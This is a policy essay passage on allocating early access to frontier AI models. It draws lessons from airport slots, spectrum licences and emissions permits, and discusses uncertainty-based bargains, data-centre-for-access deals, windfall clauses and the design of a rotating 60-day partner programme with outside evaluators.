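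GAO recommended periodically taking back some of the incumbent airlines' slots and redistributing them by lottery. In July 2000 the government awarded exemptions to several new and small airlines, which was politically easier than taking slots from anyone.

In 2008 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued rules for New York's three main airports that let existing airlines keep most of their slots but called for the agency to auction a limited number in each of the first five years. The rules would expire after ten years. The airlines' trade association and the authority that runs the airports sued, and a court suspended the rules the day before they were due to take effect. In March 2009 Congress barred such auctions for the rest of the fiscal year, and the FAA then withdrew the rules (Federal Register, 2009).

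This defeat had causes besides incumbents' lobbying. Airlines were in a recession, and federal auditors had concluded that the FAA lacked the legal power to hold auctions. An authority that may want to reallocate a right should therefore reserve the power to do so when it first grants the right.

Expiry has drawbacks even when the authority can enforce it. Oxera's *Slot allocation at an expanded Heathrow* (2019) describes a laboratory experiment in which students played airlines competing for the slots that a third runway would create. When slots expired, new entrants won a larger share than under any other system tested. But competition on individual routes was about the same as under the existing rules, and slots were used relatively inefficiently because airlines had fewer chances to trade them. Auctions led to the most efficient use of slots but reduced new entrants' share. An experiment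 with students can't show how real airlines would invest over decades, but the results suggest that opening a market to new entrants and using a scarce right efficiently are separate goals.

In *Airport slot allocation system reform*, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority supports time limits on new slots and wants the government to consider market-based methods for existing ones too. It argues that incumbent airlines hold on to slots partly because they would be hard to get back. Early AI partners might likewise hold on to access they barely used if leaving meant rejoining at the back of the queue.

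### Radio spectrum and emissions permits

Since 1934, American law has let the government license radio frequencies only for limited periods, without giving licence holders ownership. For decades officials chose licence holders by comparing applicants at hearings, and in the 1980s they used lotteries for many mobile-phone licences. Moorhouse recalls, in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), that people treated spectrum auctions as a joke when they were first seriously proposed. The first American auction, in 1994, raised more than $600 million.

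In practice, though, licence holders who met their obligations could expect renewal. When mobile companies needed frequencies that television stations were using, the government held an auction instead of waiting for the stations' licences to run out. In the auction, which ended in 2017, mobile companies paid almost $20 billion, and about half of that went to the stations that gave up frequencies. If nobody expects the authorities to enforce an expiry date, the holder has something close to ownership, and the public or newcomers may have to buy the right from the holder.

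European governments had more success taking free rights away in their carbon market. When it opened in 2005, they gave companies nearly all of their emissions permits free, mostly based on past emissions. Many power companies then charged customers for the market value of permits that had cost them nothing. Governments issued the permits for fixed trading periods, so they had to set new allocation rules every few years. From 2013 they made most power companies buy their permits. Heavy industry kept many of its free permits because it could threaten to move production abroad. A 2023 law phases these out by 2034 in industries where importers face a matching carbon charge.

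| Right | First allocation | How holders kept it | What happened when authorities reopened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| British airport slots | Mostly to airlines already using them | By using them 80% of the time | The rule survived years of consultation |
| New York airport slots | Mostly to airlines already using them | By using or trading them | A court and Congress stopped the auctions |
| American radio spectrum | Hearings, then lotteries, then auctions | By expected renewal | The government arranged to buy back television frequencies |
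| European emissions permits | Free, mostly according to past pollution | Through new free permits in each period | Most power companies lost them; heavy industry kept many |

The three records suggest that an authority can reopen an allocation most easily when the rights end on a known date, when it must make a new decision anyway, and when the holders can't leave. The last condition is a problem for AI, because a developer can threaten to keep its best model to itself.

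Airport slots differ from AI access in other ways. Two aircraft can't use a runway at once, but any number of customers can use the same model if there are enough chips. A slot stays valuable for decades, whereas exclusive access to one model loses most of its value once a better one appears, so the asset worth protecting is a partner's place at the front of the queue for every new model. Airlines also need long-lasting slots to recover the cost of their aircraft. Many early AI users have a weaker case for long terms because they invest little that general release would make worthless.

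Newcomers in these three systems were also no more dangerous than incumbents, whereas an extra user of a hacking model might make it easier to attack a power grid. No airline at Heathrow was ever likely to become more powerful than the state that issued its slots. If an AI developer could, a right to revise its access later would be worth little.

### Bargains that depend on not knowing who will win

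Moorhouse argues that some agreements are possible only while the parties are uncertain about the future. For example, a homeowner and an insurer can both benefit from a policy before lightning strikes the house, but afterwards the insurer has no reason to sell one.

He applies this to the United States and China. Suppose one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and control 10,000 units of resources, while the other falls back to 1, and each has a 50% chance of winning. Suppose also that each country values every tenfold increase in resources equally. Each would then value this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units. If they agree to split the resources, each gets 5,000, fifty times the minimum it would need to accept the deal.

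If $p$ is the chance that the United States wins, the gain from a deal is what remains after both sides have received the least they would accept:

$$10{,}000 - 10^{4p} - 10^{4(1-p)}.$$

| Chance that the stronger side wins | Gain from a deal, as a share of all resources |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 95% | 37% |
| 99% | 9% |

Either side stops accepting an even split once its chance rises above about 92%. At 99%, it demands at least 91% of the resources.

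Delaying a deal reduces the average gain from it, even if one side is already ahead. Suppose the United States has a 90% chance of winning, and news next month is equally likely to change that to 85% or 95%. A deal now would produce a gain of 6,016 units. A deal next month would produce 7,484 at 85% or 3,688 at 95%, an average of 5,586. The stronger side may still prefer to hold out for better terms, but the weaker side can offer it a larger share now, drawn from the gain they would together lose by waiting.

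The size of these gains depends on how badly the loser would do. The next table keeps the same satisfaction formula and even odds but changes what each side gets without a deal.

| Winner gets | Loser gets | Gain from a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 98% |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 40% |
| 6,000 | 4,000 | 2% |

So the argument is strong for states or developers that fear losing almost everything, but weak for two banks when one gets a model 60 days after the other. It also covers only the participants. Two leading developers could agree that whichever automated AI research first would give the other access. Both would be safer, but everyone else might face two dominant companies that no longer competed. Negotiations over such a deal would need to include representatives of the public interest, and competition authorities would have good reason to examine it.

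Enforcement is the other difficulty. Once a country is confident that it could take everything, it has a strong reason to break the deal, and no court can stop it. Moorhouse suggests that the two powers could grow in step, so that each could punish small violations before the other became too strong. They could also build AI systems that enforced the terms against their own makers, or set up a joint force to police the agreement. He is hopeful on balance but admits that a country might secretly build a decisive capability and that leaders may distrust such unfamiliar systems. A deal between companies could rely on courts, though in most common-law countries a contract generally can't assign expected income from a contract that doesn't yet exist.

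### The case for waiting

Some decisions are better made later, because in a few years people may know which AI capabilities are dangerous, how quickly they spread and who suffered from getting them late. A sharing rule based on the wrong measure could last for decades. Europe's practice of allocating emissions permits by past pollution might have lasted that long without fixed trading periods.

Moorhouse takes this objection seriously. People might sign away future resources because they can't imagine what they would do with them, and they couldn't earn the wealth back if AI had replaced their labour. In the 1990s Russia gave every citizen a voucher for a share of national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about share ownership, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

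He proposes several guardrails. Parties could be required to show that they understand a deal before signing it, and an impartial body could later cancel any deal that was clearly unwise given what people knew at the time. Society could also forbid anyone to stake more than, say, 10% of their claim on future resources, and restrict winners from using their gains for things such as building weapons. These protections would all block some good deals, and cancelling a deal helps only if someone can still make the winner comply.

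A time-limited agreement is a compromise between acting early and waiting. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But if one party has become much stronger by the time of the review, it can demand better terms, and both may race to strengthen their positions beforehand. A short agreement between two AI powers could end just as one of them pulled ahead.

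It is probably best to settle some terms of AI access early and leave others open. Developers and governments can agree now that exclusive access expires, that evaluators get access when staff do, and that nobody's eligibility depends on having been first. These rules will probably remain sensible whatever people later learn about the models. The exact length of a window, or the list of dangerous functions, can wait for evidence, as long as the agreement names who will decide and what happens if they fail to. Postponing the whole agreement would leave access with those who already have it. In RAND's simulations, too, acting early generally worked better than acting forcefully later.

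### Trading data centres for access

Leicht proposes a more practical bargain for countries without a frontier developer. They would offer American companies cheap energy, or a direct supply of it, for data centres on their territory, in return for contracts guaranteeing access to the companies' best models. If a company broke its contract, the host could cut off the power, leaving the company with a data centre it had paid for but couldn't use. If Washington ordered a company to end the host's access, Leicht expects American technology firms to lobby hard against the order.

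This has an advantage over most of the other terms because the weaker party holds something the stronger one has already paid for. It doesn't depend on a foreign court to act, and it adds computing capacity, which makes it easier to serve more customers.

A host country's leverage shrinks as the developer grows. Suppose the country hosts 10% of a developer's computing capacity, and the developer doubles its capacity everywhere else each year. After three years the host has less than 1.5% of the total, and the developer would hardly notice losing it. Chips also lose value. If the developer spends $20 billion on chips that last five years, it has about $4 billion at stake after four, and it might even ship the chips home. The host could release land and power in stages, each conditional on prompt access to the latest models, so that it always has something left to offer that the developer wants.

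The wording of the guarantee matters as much. A promise of "frontier access" might let the developer deliver every model two months late, or supply too little computing to be useful. A better contract would give the host's firms each model on the same day as comparable American firms, with a minimum amount of computing. It should also require the developer to pay compensation if its own government orders an interruption, because a company can't promise to disobey an order like the June export-control directive.

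Leicht expects developers to worry about theft of model weights from poorly secured data centres, so the host would have to spend money on security before it could ask for much. Only countries with spare power, land or political support for construction can offer to host at all. Some countries could bargain with other assets. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes machines that chip factories depend on, and other countries host American military bases. Leicht thinks none of these positions is permanent, but each gives a country time to find the next one. He also accepts that his plan leaves the host deeply dependent on American technology. The plan protects a host better against losing access next year than against a developer that has become more powerful than everyone else.

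### Sharing income instead of access

If a model is too dangerous to share widely, its owner could share the profits from it instead. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a windfall clause, a promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they became extraordinarily large, for instance more than 1% of the world's economic output. Suppose the threshold were $1 trillion a year and the company owed 20% of everything above it. It would owe $200 billion on profits of $2 trillion, a tenth of the total, but nothing if its profits were $100 billion.

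The clause relies on the same uncertainty as Moorhouse's bargains. A company that thinks such profits unlikely expects to give up little by signing today, whereas signing once it has them would mean giving up hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The clause is also compatible with strict limits on dangerous functions, since people can benefit from a company's profits without using its hacking model.

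However, money doesn't replace everything that access provides. A competitor that lost its customers during a period of exclusive access would get nothing unless the clause named it as a recipient. The public would have income but no say in how the company used its AI. The money could also come too late, because during a takeoff a developer would probably reinvest everything it earned in chips and research, and could become immensely powerful while reporting no profit.

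Like any promise of future income, the clause also works only if someone can collect. A company that owed $200 billion a year could afford very good lawyers to contest the debt, and might move its profits to a subsidiary that had never signed. Giving a public fund shares in the company now would solve part of this problem. The fund would gain as soon as the company's value rose, and it could vote. The other owners might still ignore the fund or dilute its stake, but they would have to take something it already owned, which is harder than failing to pay.

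### Checking a 60-day programme

Imagine that a developer gives each new model to fifty partners 60 days before general customers. Its own staff start using the model for research six weeks before the partners do. The programme has these clauses:

| Clause | Weak point | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Partners get the model 60 days early | The staff's head start is really 102 days, and nobody outside knows it | Publish the date when staff first used the model |
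| Partners keep their places for the next model | The same firms always go first | End every place on day 60 and fill half of the next group by lottery among qualified newcomers |
| Applicants must have handled a restricted model safely before | Only earlier partners can show this | Accept a security audit or a supervised trial instead |
| General release comes on day 60 if the developer considers its safeguards ready | The developer can delay for ever | Publish the tests beforehand and let an outside evaluator judge them |
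| Partners may use the model for any lawful purpose | They can use a security programme to win customers | Allow repairs and defence only, and keep records of use |
| An evaluator gets the model on day 30 | The evaluator misses the research stage and has little time | Start on the same day as the staff, with a right to report problems |

If the model fails its tests on day 60, outsiders don't get the risky functions, and the partners can use them only for supervised repairs. The evaluator retests the model every two weeks. If the evaluator doesn't report, a substitute named in the agreement takes over, so the developer gains nothing by obstructing the test.

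People who maintain software that much of the internet uses should be exempt from rotation and get the model every time, because newcomers would take weeks to learn the code. The programme could reserve places for these maintainers, limit their use of the model to that work, and rotate the other places among banks and technology companies.

The repaired programme still does little about the developer's own research. A regulator could require the developer to stop using a model for research until the model passed the tests, but would need access to the laboratory, perhaps through an embedded evaluator, to check compliance. Enforcing this restriction would give the developer a strong reason to pass the tests quickly, but also a reason to pressure the evaluator, so someone other than the developer should choose and pay the evaluator.

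Now suppose models arrive every 45 days. By the earlier formula, the partners as a group are always ahead of the public. For them to be ahead at most a third of the time, the window for ordinary work has to shrink to 15 days. The agreement should set the window as a share of the interval between models, so nobody has to renegotiate it when progress speeds up.

Fifteen days may be far too short for repairs, so the hacking functions can keep a separate 60-day window, with its own tests and the ban on competitive use. If the developer divides 200 qualified organizations into four groups and gives each new model to the next group, each group has the newest model for 45 days out of every 180. No company would then always have better tools than its competitors, although outsiders would still be behind.

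The programme's other dates would need to change too. A one-year partnership agreement would cover eight models, so it should end after a year or three models, whichever comes first. An evaluation team that needs 60 days per model could no longer keep up and would have to become two teams. Any extension of the restriction should last at most 15 days and require a published reason, because two or three routine extensions would keep it in place after the next model arrives.

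If models arrived even faster, early access would stop being a good way to help defenders. With a new model every 15 days, early access for a third of the interval would last five days, and few partners could learn to use the model and repair anything in that time. It would be better for the developer itself to run the newest model on the defenders' code and send them the fixes, as Anthropic's security product already does in part. Defenders would then not need early access, but the developer would know about every flaw before anyone else, so the embedded evaluator would also need to see its records of those flaws.
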